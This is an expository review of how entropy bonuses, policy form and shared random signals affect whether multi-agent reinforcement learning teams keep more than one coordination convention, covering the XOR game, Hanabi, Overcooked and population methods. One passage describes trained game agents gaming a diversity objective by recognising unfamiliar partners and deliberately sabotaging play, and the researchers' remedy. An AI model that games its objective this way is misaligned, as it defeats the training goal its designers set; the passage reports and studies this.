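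Other methods approximate the entropy. *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (2026) trains an extra network to estimate the part of the density that is hard to calculate, and *FLAG* (2026) replaces the entropy with a quantity that is easier to compute. Ageev and colleagues describe two earlier methods. DIME uses a lower bound on the entropy, and SAC-Flow uses the log-density of the whole sequence of intermediate actions. SAC-Flow's measure also counts randomness in the intermediate steps, so it can be high even when the final actions are similar.

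DEFlow, Ageev and colleagues' own method, calculates the density of the final action directly, but has to solve a system of equations for all the steps at once. On four docking tasks, each with several goals, it covered about 10% more of the goals on average than the strongest alternative.

### A richer policy with the same objective

A richer policy removes the limit on the number of peaks, but keeping more than one still does not increase expected return. In the steering example, only the entropy term favours an even split between left and right.

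Li and colleagues also credit accurate entropy estimates with preventing mode collapse in their flow policy. Zhang and colleagues' unrestricted policy developed two peaks without an entropy term, but only temporarily, and the two actions were not equally good.

Flexible policies can collapse even when they learn by imitation, without any reward. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) trained diffusion policies to push a T-shaped object clockwise or anticlockwise, with equal numbers of demonstrations of each in every training batch. In all ten training runs, the policy ended up pushing almost always in one direction, which differed between runs.

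The form of the policy also doesn't explain why the robot at the wall collapsed onto one action, because its softmax policy could represent an even split between the two from the start.

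## Why independent randomness cannot hold two conventions in a one-step team game

A policy with a single peak cannot favour two separate good actions. Teams face a similar limit even when each member's policy can represent any distribution, because the members usually sample their actions independently. Each agent may be able to play its part in either of two conventions, but nothing makes them all pick the same one.

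### The XOR game

The smallest game with this problem is the XOR game, named after the logical operation "exclusive or". Two agents each choose action 1 or action 2 at the same time. The team earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Two people who meet at a narrow doorway are in much the same position, since one has to wait while the other goes first, and it doesn't matter who goes first.

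The game has two conventions, each with a reward of 1. In the first, agent 1 chooses action 1 and agent 2 chooses action 2. In the second, they swap actions. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses this game to show that agents who choose independently can hold only one of the two conventions.

Independent agents follow a factorised policy, in which the probability of a pair of actions is the product of two separate probabilities:

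π(a₁, a₂) = π₁(a₁)·π₂(a₂)

Many team methods take this form, including the one in *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

Let p be the probability that agent 1 follows the first convention, and q the probability that agent 2 does. The team succeeds if both follow the first convention or both follow the second, so its expected payoff is

J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The probability of a clash is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The team earns the full payoff only if both terms are zero. If p is above zero, the first term is zero only when q = 1, and the second is then zero only when p = 1. If p is zero, the second term is zero only when q = 0. Both agents must therefore be deterministic, and the team uses a single convention.

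Two agents who each toss a fair coin in the XOR game earn only 0.5 on average, so mixing conventions independently lowers their expected return. The robot at the wall, by contrast, could divide its trips between left and right without losing anything.

Even a little variety is expensive. Let s₁ = pq be the share of rounds on the first convention and s₂ = (1 − p)(1 − q) the share on the second. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so

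√s₁ + √s₂ ≤ (p + q)/2 + (2 − p − q)/2 = 1

A team that uses the second convention in 1% of rounds can use the first in at most 81%, so it clashes in at least 18%. If it uses the second in 10% of rounds, it clashes in at least 43%.

### Adding entropy

In a one-step game, an entropy bonus and the maximum-entropy objective are the same thing, because there are no later choices. The entropy of two independent draws is the sum of their separate entropies, so the agents maximise

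F(p, q) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) + α[H(p) + H(q)]

where H(p) and H(q) are the entropies of the two agents' choices. Setting the slope with respect to p to zero gives

log[p/(1 − p)] = (2q − 1)/α

and the condition for q is the same with p and q exchanged. The right-hand side is the payoff advantage of the first convention for agent 1, divided by the temperature. Each agent therefore follows the soft-optimal policy for its partner's current behaviour.

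Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study this condition in a class of games that includes all shared-payoff games. They prove that a smooth version of Q-learning keeps raising the sum of the payoff and the weighted entropies, and converges to points that satisfy the condition.

To find those points in the XOR game, let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1. Both run from −1 to 1, and zero is a fair coin. The two conditions become

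x = tanh(y/2α), y = tanh(x/2α)

The function tanh(u) is always closer to zero than u, unless u is zero. At a temperature of 0.5 or more, the first equation therefore makes x closer to zero than y, and the second makes y closer to zero than x. Both can hold only if x and y are zero, so the only solution is the coin flip, which has an expected return of 0.5.

Below 0.5, two more solutions appear. If x were larger than y, the equations would make y larger than x, so the two must be equal. They satisfy x = tanh(x/2α), which now has one solution on each side of zero as well as the one at zero. The coin flip has also become unstable. If both agents shift by a small amount δ towards the same convention, F changes by about

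(2 − 4α)δ²

This is positive when α is below 0.5, so training enlarges any slight shared leaning until the team settles near one convention.

At a temperature of 0.25, each agent follows the favoured convention 97.9% of the time, and the team earns 0.958. The soft-optimal policy for a central controller that chooses both actions together uses each convention 49.1% of the time and earns 0.982.

| Temperature | Each independent agent follows the favoured convention | Rounds on the other convention | Payoff of independent agents | Payoff of joint policy |
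|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 86% | 2.1% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 0.2% | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.05% | 0.96 | 0.98 |

(At 0.5, neither convention is favoured.) The independent agents remain slightly random at a temperature of 0.25, but they hardly ever both follow the second convention. They clash about 90 times for each round in which they do.

If the agents have different temperatures α₁ and α₂, the threshold becomes α₁α₂ = 0.25. So if one agent's temperature is 2.5, neither convention is possible unless its partner's temperature is below 0.1.

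An entropy target, as in the later version of soft actor-critic, does not help either. If each agent must keep an entropy of at least 0.5, independent agents do best with an 80/20 split each, which earns 0.68. A joint policy with the same total entropy could use both conventions equally and earn 0.91.

Raising the temperature and then lowering it may change which convention the team uses, but the team still ends up with only one. Leonardos and Piliouras tested such schedules on Stag Hunt, a game in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1.5 if both play safe. If only one plays safe, that player earns 2 and the other earns nothing. The agents started close to full cooperation, but after a period of high exploration they settled permanently on playing safe. In a game where the better outcome was also the less risky one, the same kind of schedule led to the better outcome.

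### More agents and more conventions

Fu and colleagues extend the XOR game to n agents with n actions each. In this permutation game, the team earns 1 if all the agents choose different actions and 0 otherwise. There are n! conventions, one for each way of assigning the actions to the agents.

They state that the optimal independent policy has zero entropy. Their proof gives only one deterministic example, but a short argument rules out random policies. Suppose a team always succeeds although one agent sometimes chooses action a and sometimes action b. Because the agents choose independently, any combination of actions that the other n − 1 agents sometimes choose will occur sometimes with a and sometimes with b. But only one action completes the set for that combination, so the team must fail in one of the two cases.

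An autoregressive policy avoids this problem by letting the agents choose in turn, with each agent seeing the earlier choices. For two agents, the probability of a pair is

π(a₁, a₂) = π₁(a₁)·π₂(a₂|a₁)

The second factor may now depend on the first agent's action. By the chain rule of probability, policies of this form can represent any distribution over joint actions. In the permutation game, each agent can choose uniformly at random among the actions that no earlier agent has taken, which gives all n! conventions the same probability. The team always succeeds, and its policy has an entropy of log(n!).

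In the XOR game at a temperature of 0.25, agent 1 would choose each action with probability 0.5, and agent 2 would choose the opposite of agent 1's action 98.2% of the time. This is exactly the soft-optimal joint policy.

Fu and colleagues trained independent and autoregressive policies on the four-agent game, where 24 of the 256 joint actions earn a reward. The independent agents always settled on one of the 24, while the autoregressive policy learned to use all 24. Four independent agents that each chose evenly among their actions would succeed in only 9.4% of rounds.

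### Crossing a bridge

The same paper tests a longer task called Bridge. Two agents start on opposite sides of a narrow bridge, and each has to reach the other's starting point. They cannot pass each other on the bridge, so one must step aside and wait. At every step, each agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal.

Independent agents learned to get the best possible return, −0.48, but the same agent crossed first every time. When both agents stood at the ends of the bridge, the entropy of the independent policies was 0.01, compared with 0.74 for the autoregressive policy. An even choice between two fixed joint actions has an entropy of 0.69.

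The comparison is not entirely fair, because Fu and colleagues gave the autoregressive policy an entropy weight of 0.05 instead of their general setting of 0.01. Both weights are far below the threshold in the XOR game, so the larger one would probably not have let independent agents keep both solutions. But Bridge has different rewards, and Fu and colleagues do not report results for independent agents trained with the larger weight.

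Having the agents choose in turn was not enough to produce variety either. The autoregressive policy was trained in stages within each update, first on the first agent's choice alone, then on the first two choices together. Without this staging, its entropy fell to 0.02. It could represent both solutions but still collapsed onto one, much as the robot's softmax policy did at the wall.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that autoregressive policies learn more slowly than independent ones, especially in games with many agents, and require every agent to send its action to those that choose after it. Their tests on StarCraft combat and simulated football also gave weaker evidence of variety. The autoregressive teams discovered new tactics, such as two soldiers attacking alternately so that an enemy kept turning between them and never reached either, but the researchers found it hard to see several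 distinct strategies within a single policy.

### Losing variety without losing payoff

The limit on independent agents is not a limit on how well they can perform, though it is easy to mistake for one. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five drones, exactly two of which must climb to a high altitude. If each drone climbs with probability 0.4, the team succeeds 34.56% of the time, which the paper describes as the most that independent policies can achieve.

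That figure is the maximum only if all the drones use the same probability. If two particular drones always climb and the other three never do, the team succeeds every time, and its policies are still independent. But with independent policies, the team cannot vary which two drones climb without sometimes failing.

One network often controls the whole team, which is a problem if its input doesn't distinguish the agents. In the XOR game, both agents then choose action 1 with the same probability u, so the team's expected return is 2u(1 − u), which is never more than 0.5. In Bridge, a shared network of this kind reached a return of −0.64. Adding each agent's number to the input was enough to reach the best possible return.

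Wang, Ye and Lu (2022) prove a general version of this point in *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution*. When every agent sees the full state, any policy in which the agents' choices depend on each other has an independent counterpart with the same expected return. If the original policy divides its probability between two equally good pairs, the counterpart always chooses the same one. Their training method learns a policy in which agents choose in turn, then extracts an independent policy that preserves the return but not the variety.

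Imitating a varied team can be worse than settling on one convention. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching*, by Lee, Lee and Zhang (2025), describes MAC-Flow, which learns a joint policy from recorded team play and then trains independent agents to copy it. Lee et al. say the copies preserve the joint policy's several modes, but by their own definition an exact copy exists only if the joint policy is a product of independent policies. In the XOR game, agents who copy an even mix of the two conventions each choose either action with probability 0.5, so the team earns 0.5 on average. A team that copied only the recordings of one convention would earn 1.

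### A shared random signal

Agents can hold several conventions without exchanging messages if they all see the same random signal. In the XOR game, one shared coin toss is enough, with both agents following the first convention on heads and the second on tails. Each agent acts deterministically once it has seen the coin, but the team uses each convention half the time and the agents never clash.

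Lee, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, write such a policy as an average of factorised policies, one for each value of the signal h:

π(a₁, a₂) = Σ_h ρ(h)·π₁(a₁|h)·π₂(a₂|h)

where ρ(h) is the probability of the signal. They prove that K conventions require at most log₂ K shared bits, rounded up. The 24 conventions of the four-agent permutation game therefore need five bits.

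They also tested the idea on a continuous-action version of the XOR game, in which the valid pairs were (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). Agents trained with MAC-Flow spread over all four combinations of signs. An improved training method concentrated the joint policy on the two valid pairs, but the independent agents that copied it still produced invalid pairs. When the agents also received a shared signal, they concentrated on the valid pairs. These results separate errors in the joint policy from the limit that independent draws impose.

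The agents can produce the signal themselves by all running the same random-number generator on information they can all see. The paper notes that such a public signal is not always available.

*MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) already used this idea, mainly to improve exploration. It drew a shared signal at the start of each episode and gave it to every agent, so the team could try one joint strategy for a whole episode instead of varying each agent's actions separately. In a ten-step game with a best return of 13, MAVEN reached 13, while QMIX, in which each agent explores randomly on its own, stopped at 10.

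A signal is useful only if the agents respond to it. In the XOR game, a team that follows the first convention on both heads and tails also earns 1, so expected return gives it no reason to respond. Mahajan and colleagues therefore rewarded mutual information between the signal and the team's behaviour, which measures how much the behaviour reveals about the signal:

I = H(h) − H(h | behaviour)

With a fair coin, I is 0.69 if heads and tails lead to different conventions, and zero if they lead to the same one. Unlike an ordinary entropy bonus, this term does not reward randomness that is unrelated to the shared signal.

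### A two-step game

Agents can also create a shared signal through their own actions. Suppose they play a practice round of the XOR game with no reward, see both choices, and then play once for the usual reward. In the practice round, agent 1 tosses a fair coin to choose its action. In the rewarded round, agent 1 repeats that action and agent 2 chooses the other one.

The team always earns 1 and uses each convention half the time. Within a round, neither agent sends a message or sees the other's action before choosing. Each agent draws independently given its own history, which is how Forkel and colleagues define team policies. Once the practice choices are fixed, the earlier proof still applies to the paid round, and both agents are indeed deterministic at that point. But the practice choices vary from game to game, and the convention varies with them.

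Independent randomness is therefore enough for the team to vary its convention in this game, but an entropy term does not ensure that it will. At a temperature of 0.25, two random choices in the practice round earn an entropy bonus of 0.347. The best one-step policies add 1.010 in the payoff round, counting payoff and entropy bonus combined. The total is 1.356 whether the agents use the practice round to choose a convention or ignore it and always use the first convention.

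If the practice round is also rewarded, the coin toss lowers the expected return by half a point, however long the game lasts. Agent 2 cannot know agent 1's first choice, so the team clashes half the time in the first round. It then follows the same rule as before and succeeds in every later round. Over 100 rounds, its average total reward is 99.5, and it uses each convention equally often from the second round on.

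This matters for interpreting an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who adapted the four-goal test so that two agents controlled one moving point. Soft Q-learning had reached every goal on the original test. In the adapted version, the point moved only if both agents chose the same direction. A central controller learned to reach several goals, and so did agents whose training took account of each other's choices. FOP, a maximum-entropy method with independent agents, learned no useful behaviour.

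Independent policies could reach all four goals after a short delay if both agents can see where the point is. Each agent can choose directions at random until the point moves, then keep going the same way. With four directions, their first match would take four attempts on average. The researchers suggest that independent policies could not express the necessary coordination, but the failure is probably due in part to how FOP learns as well as to what it can represent.

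### The assumption behind the impossibility

The impossibility holds only if the agents' draws are independent when they commit to a convention, with no earlier random event that both can use to coordinate. A factorised policy does not guarantee this, because its agents may have seen the same coin toss, earlier move or random change in their surroundings. Their choices can then be correlated even though each agent draws separately.

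Giving agents more information helps only if that information varies. The method in *Action-Graph Policies* lets each agent use a summary of every agent's observations and available actions before they all choose at once. Gupta and colleagues report success rates of 80% to 95% on coordination tasks where other methods reached 10% to 25%. But once the observations are fixed, the joint policy is again a product of separate policies. In the XOR game the observations never change, so the method could not hold both conventions and still earn the full payoff.

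For independent randomness to fail, mixing conventions must also lower the team's return. If one agent holds a door open while another carries a box through it on either shoulder, the two conventions differ only in which shoulder the second agent uses. That agent can choose a shoulder at random, without coordinating with the first, and without reducing the team's return.

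## What more randomness does in trained teams

The impossibility result for one-step games does not show what an entropy bonus does in longer games, where agents learn from samples and can often watch one another. Forkel and colleagues proved that a strong enough entropy bonus leads every training run to the same team policy, and they tested that prediction in three cooperative games.

### Why separate runs end at the same policy

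Training with an entropy bonus comes to rest when the pull of the reward and the pull of the entropy term cancel. At such a resting point, each agent's logit for an action a is

θ(a) = Q(a)/α + constant

where Q(a) is the reward the agent can expect after choosing a, given how its partners currently behave. As in the XOR game, a slight shared leaning can grow into a convention at a low temperature α. At a high temperature, each agent's response is weaker than the change that caused it, so the leaning dies out.

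To prove this in general, Forkel and colleagues divide the update by α and study what happens as 1/α rises from zero. At zero, only the entropy term remains, and the only resting point is the uniformly random policy. For small 1/α, the implicit function theorem guarantees that this resting point moves smoothly and does not split in two. The rewards are bounded, so the entropy term pulls very large logits back. Training from any start therefore comes close enough to the resting point to converge to it.

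The policy is symmetric because there is only one resting point. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of its actions, observations and states that leaves the rewards and rules unchanged. Applying such a relabelling to a resting point also gives a resting point. If only one exists, the relabelling must leave the policy unchanged, so the policy cannot favour either of two conventions that differ only in their labels.

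In the three-action game from the opening section, matching on either of the first two actions earns 2, and the third action always earns 1. Forkel and colleagues found that separate runs start to agree at a temperature between 1.0 and 1.2. A short calculation gives a threshold of 1.10. If both players choose each of the first two actions with probability p, a small leaning by one player toward either action causes a leaning 4p/α times as large in the other's response, where α is the temperature. This factor equals 1 at a temperature of 1.10, where p is 0.274, and leanings shrink at higher temperatures.

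The theorem covers policies with a separate logit for each action at each history, trained with exact gradients in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended it to noisy gradients, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and now state the extension as a conjecture.

The theorem does not guarantee a good policy either. In the XOR game, the only symmetric policy is for each player to toss a coin independently, which earns 0.5 on average. Players from different low-entropy teams also average 0.5 when paired, so a strong entropy bonus there makes partners compatible without raising their average score.

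### Why crediting future entropy can undo the agreement

The result holds for the simple entropy bonus in PPO, but not for the maximum-entropy objective of soft actor-critic. Forkel and colleagues show this by adding a second round to the three-action game. If the players earn 2 in the first round, each then chooses among ten actions that all earn nothing. The second round therefore adds only entropy, up to 2 log 10, or about 4.61.

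With the simple bonus, the players ignore second-round entropy when they make their first choice. Under the maximum-entropy objective, two players who always match on the first action collect an entropy reward of 4.61α from the second round, where α is the temperature. If they chose uniformly in the first round, they would reach the second round in two cases out of nine and collect 3.22α in total. A higher temperature therefore strengthens the incentive to settle on one of the two conventions, and different runs can still settle on different ones.

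### Removing the randomness after training

A temperature high enough to make runs agree also makes the agents play badly. Forkel and colleagues therefore make each policy greedy after training, so that an agent always takes its most likely action. By the formula for θ(a), this is also the action with the highest expected reward. In the three-action game at a temperature of 1.2, each player chooses the third action only 44% of the time and the team averages 0.69. The greedy versions always choose the third action and earn 1, the most any symmetric policy can earn.

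Greedy play works only if the trained policy ranks the actions correctly, and that ranking depends on partners who were still acting randomly during training. In another example, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob earns the team 10 points for guessing the pet correctly or loses 10 for a wrong guess. Alice can send the signal "on" or "off", give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, for 1 point. Partners who share a private code for the two signals earn 10, but partners with opposite codes score −10. Showing the pet earns 7 with any sensible partner.

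Training at temperatures of 8.1 to 8.5 produced greedy policies that show the pet. When the penalty for showing it was 8 points instead of 3, the best symmetric policy earned 2 points, but high-temperature training taught Alice to end the game for 1 point. Bob's randomness during training explains both results. At a temperature of 8.3, he names the right pet only about 70% of the time even after seeing it, so showing it is worth about 6.6 points before the penalty. This makes showing the pet worthwhile when the penalty is 3 points, but not when it is 8.

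Teams fail in a smaller game for a similar reason. Two players earn 3 for matching on either the first or second action, 2 for matching on the third, and nothing otherwise. While both players are nearly random, the first two actions look better than the third. The greedy policy then splits evenly between those two and averages 1.5, although always choosing the third action would earn 2.

### Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai

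In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The team scores up to 25 points for playing cards in the right order. Hints can carry private codes, so other players may not understand the hints of a team that has only played with itself.

Forkel and colleagues trained teams with independent PPO, in which each agent acts and learns from its own observations. The networks had memory of earlier turns, and each run lasted ten billion steps. For the two-player game, they compared entropy weights from 0.01 to 0.10, then trained new teams at the best weight so that a lucky batch would not inflate the scores. The table gives the average scores of greedy policies over four runs per setting, or five runs per setting in the five-player game. The higher entropy weight in the table was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five.

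| Players | Self-play, weight 0.01 | Cross-play, weight 0.01 | Self-play, higher weight | Cross-play, higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With four or five players, low-entropy teams scored almost perfectly in self-play but very poorly when players from different teams were mixed. The higher entropy weight lowered self-play scores by less than 0.8 points and removed most of the gap between self-play and cross-play. In the five-player game, a network that processes public and private information separately raised the cross-play score further, to 23.59. The two-player cross-play score also beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a method designed specifically to produce compatible partners.

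The size of the improvement is less certain than it looks in the table. Another batch of four two-player runs, with the same reported settings and an entropy weight of 0.01, scored 22.78 in cross-play instead of 15.45. Low-entropy training seems to produce compatible teams in some batches but not in others.

Cross-play also depends on settings other than the entropy weight. In PPO, lower values of the parameter λ make advantage estimates rely more on the critic's predictions. At an entropy weight of 0.05, the two-player cross-play score was 24.48 with λ at 0.9 but 7.94 with λ at 0.5, although self-play scores were about the same. Forkel and colleagues suggest that a critic whose errors happen to favour one convention can push the policy towards it. Networks without memory also needed much higher entropy weights before separate runs became compatible.

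In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and must fetch ingredients, cook soup and serve it without blocking each other. Earlier studies had used entropy weights of at most 0.1, some as low as 0.005. Forkel and colleagues tested weights up to 0.50. As the weight rose, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores narrowed, and the cross-play scores of greedy policies could keep improving up to 0.50.

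The method failed in Yokai, a cooperative card game that depends on remembering what each player has seen. The gap between self-play and cross-play closed only at entropy weights so high that the agents no longer learned to play effectively. Making the policies greedy did not fix this. Forkel and colleagues infer that the entropy weight needed to close the gap in Yokai is probably too high for agents to coordinate at all.

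### Less variety across runs

These results are good evidence that entropy can help an agent play with partners it did not train with, at least when those partners trained in the same way. They do not show that entropy helps one team hold several conventions. Low-entropy Hanabi teams that cannot play together must each be using a different convention, whereas teams trained at the higher entropy weight have compatible ones. More entropy therefore probably reduced the variety across runs. Making the policies greedy also removes nearly all the randomness that remained within each team.

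Cross-play scores alone cannot prove that two teams behave identically, because they may differ in ways that do not affect a partner, or adapt to the partner's habits during a game. Forkel and colleagues did not count the conventions in their trained policies, so the case for a single shared convention rests mainly on the theorem.

### Escaping a poor convention

Maximum-entropy methods for teams usually aim instead to avoid settling early on a poor way of cooperating. One of the best known is heterogeneous-agent soft actor-critic (HASAC), which *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduced in 2023. During training, HASAC updates the agents one after another, and each update takes account of those before it. The agents still draw their actions independently when they act.

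When calculations are exact, HASAC converges to a quantal response equilibrium, where each agent's policy is the soft-optimal response to the others' policies. A game can have several such equilibria, as the XOR game does at low temperatures, and the convergence theorem does not determine which one training reaches.

In a small game, more randomness helped two agents find the best joint choice. Each agent chooses A, B or C, and matching on these earns 5, 10 or 20 respectively. Both start with a 60% chance of choosing A. MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, settled on A because neither agent could gain by changing alone. HASAC also settled on A at a temperature of 1, but at 5 it always chose C. At 15, both agents chose C in only 56% of rounds. Even when HASAC succeeded, it used a single convention, which was the right outcome here because C earns the most.

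HASAC had the best result on 31 of 35 tasks across six benchmarks. It learned to catch and lift objects with two simulated robot hands, which PPO-style methods failed to do within ten million steps, and it found better strategies in simulated football. In a StarCraft battle of five marines against six, it won 90% of games, compared with 77.5% for the next best method. With six hydralisks against eight zealots, it won 95%, compared with 85%. On the Corridor map, it won 90%, while MAPPO won 97.5%.

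HASAC reuses old data and PPO-style methods do not, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of entropy. A cleaner test on a simulated four-legged robot compared HASAC with a variant that learned deterministic policies and explored by adding fixed noise. The variant got less reward, and its results varied more between runs. This is fairly strong evidence that learned randomness helps a team find a better strategy. But the tests measured only reward and win rates, so they do not show whether a trained team can use more than one strategy. HASAC also uses the objective that Forkel and colleagues criticise, so even a very high temperature does not guarantee that separate runs will agree.

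*Diffusing to Coordinate* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, February 2026) combines the same idea with diffusion policies. Its method, OMAD, cannot compute the entropy of these policies exactly, so it computes a lower bound for each agent and rewards the sum. On ten tasks with moving particles and simulated robots, OMAD reached the same performance as the best earlier methods in 2.5 to 5 times fewer training steps. On a four-legged robot, however, rewarding entropy too strongly, with a fixed weight of 0.1, prevented training from converging. Weights of 0.01 and 0.001 worked well, as did automatic tuning.

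Li and colleagues also measured exploration on that robot by dividing two of its state variables into a grid and counting the cells visited in the first 250,000 steps. OMAD visited 68.3% of the cells and HASAC 55.0%. The policies kept changing over those steps, so the higher coverage is evidence that OMAD searched more widely, not that its final team has several strategies.

OMAD rewards what the paper calls joint entropy, but each agent still samples its action independently, as in the XOR game. If two agents each have an action distribution with two peaks, the team's joint distribution has peaks at all four combinations, including any that clash.

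### Independent agents with two assignments

*TeamFlowRL* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a result that is harder for sceptics to explain. It trained flow policies to imitate recorded team play, then improved them with a PPO-style method that rewards the whole team. The agents share one network, but each draws its own random noise.

In a task called Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks, A, B and C. Zou and colleagues ran their trained team 64 times from one fixed starting scene. In 35 runs, agents 1, 2 and 3 went to C, A and B respectively. In 28 runs, they went to A, C and B. In the remaining run, they left a landmark uncovered. A Gaussian policy trained on the same recordings covered all the landmarks in 63 runs, but it always sent each agent to the same landmark.

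Agent 3 went to B under both assignments, so the only choice was which of the other two agents took A and which took C. This has the same structure as the XOR game. If agents 1 and 2 had each picked a landmark independently, in the observed proportions, and stuck with it, they would have picked the same one about half the time, and around 32 of the 64 runs would have failed. Only one run failed, so the agents must have used some information to coordinate after they started moving.

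The most likely explanation is that the agents could see each other. Spread lasts many steps, so two agents heading for the same landmark have time to separate, much as the players in the two-step game use a practice round to choose a convention. In the standard version of Spread, each agent observes the others' positions, though the paper describes its agents' input only as a local observation.

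The policy's design also supports this explanation. In Spread, each agent draws new noise at every step and has no memory of earlier steps, so its choice of landmark can persist only through what it observes, such as positions and speeds. Repeating the 64 runs with the other agents' positions hidden would test this directly. If the team still used both assignments with almost no failures, mutual observation could not be the explanation.

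The recordings may explain why two assignments were available. A flow policy imitates the whole distribution of its training data, so it would start with both assignments if the recordings contained both. Zou and colleagues do not report how often each assignment occurred in the recordings, or in the policy before the second stage of training. That stage had no entropy term, so an entropy bonus cannot have produced the variety.

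The second stage nonetheless lasted 50 million steps and raised the team's normalised score on Spread from 73 to 111. Whether both assignments came from the recordings or emerged later, training for team return eliminated neither. This is evidence that such training does not always destroy variety within a practical run. However, the evidence comes from one starting scene, and the method limits the size of each update, which may have helped preserve what the policy had already learned.

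The same paper's experiments with two robot arms found much less variety. Neither arm directly observed the other, though both could follow the objects they were moving. When Zou and colleagues repeatedly ran a task in which the arms pass a cube between them, the flow policy's paths varied by 1.6 centimetres, compared with 0.3 for the Gaussian policy, but stayed around a single route. This fits the explanation based on mutual observation, but it could also have happened because the demonstrations contained only one route.

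### Populations trained to differ

A more direct way to obtain several conventions is to train a population of teams that behave differently, then train one agent to play with all of them. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, did this by rewarding the entropy of the population's average policy. Each member receives

r(s,a) − α log π̄(a|s)

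where π̄ is the average of all the members' policies. Suppose one member always goes left and another always goes right. Each has zero entropy, but their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69. The bonus can therefore reward differences between members even when each one is predictable. The final agent then trains with all the members, and more often with those it finds hardest to work with.

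The bonus rewards ordinary randomness as much as this kind of variety, because when two members both toss a coin, their average policy also has an entropy of 0.69. In one Overcooked kitchen, Counter Circuit, raising the weight from 0 to 0.04 increased the population's entropy from 0.99 to 1.79. That is the maximum for the game's six actions, so the average policy had become almost completely random. This increase is not evidence that the population learned useful conventions.

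With suitable settings, the final agent scored higher than agents from self-play and other population methods in all five kitchens when its partner was a model trained to imitate people. With real people, it had the best average score over the five kitchens and did about as well as human pairs. In one circular kitchen, self-play agents had learned to carry soup in only one direction. The agent from Zhao and colleagues went clockwise or anticlockwise depending on where its human partner stood, so it had learned both conventions.

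Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to measuring variety by differences in actions. Two pairs of cooks may walk different routes but divide the work in the same way, so any member of one pair can work with a member of the other. They instead treat two conventions as different if a player using one scores badly with a player using the other. Their method, CoMeDi, trains conventions one at a time, each to score well in self-play and badly with the earlier convention it is most compatible with.

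An agent can cheat at this by recognising unfamiliar partners and sabotaging the game. A cook might put a plate in an odd place and refuse to work if the partner does not pick it up. Sarkar and colleagues call such signals handshakes. Their remedy, mixed-play, starts some games with a mix of self-play and cross-play moves, then switches without warning to self-play, where the agent is rewarded for doing well. An agent that sabotages games after an unfamiliar opening therefore loses reward.

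One test of this used a game in which two players on a short beam try to land on the same spot. Without mixed-play, a player deliberately stepped off the beam in 16% of cross-play games. With a moderate weight on mixed-play, no player did this, and the new convention earned the maximum score in self-play. With twice that weight, the new convention was less distinct, and 24% of cross-play games had a perfect score.

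CoMeDi's final agent learned from eight conventions and played with 25 people in the circular Overcooked kitchen. It scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.48 for an agent trained without mixed-play, 2.24 for an agent trained with a population whose members differed in their actions, and 2.08 for a self-play agent. The same people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner.

Knowing several conventions may explain only part of this gain. Of the 25 people, 20 mostly followed the convention that ordinary self-play had found, but the self-play agent still did worst. Nobody followed any one convention perfectly, so CoMeDi's agent probably also benefited from having seen more of the situations that arise when a partner does something unexpected.

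In Hanabi, high-entropy training has since surpassed these population methods at making separately trained programs compatible. Forkel and colleagues report higher cross-play scores than all the earlier specialised algorithms they cite, including Trajectory Diversity, a population method that Zhao and colleagues had used as a baseline in Overcooked. They also cite rational policy gradient, a newer method from 2025 that aims to train robust and diverse teams. But Forkel and colleagues' Overcooked experiments paired programs only with each other, so they do not show whether a high-entropy agent would match CoMeDi with human partners.
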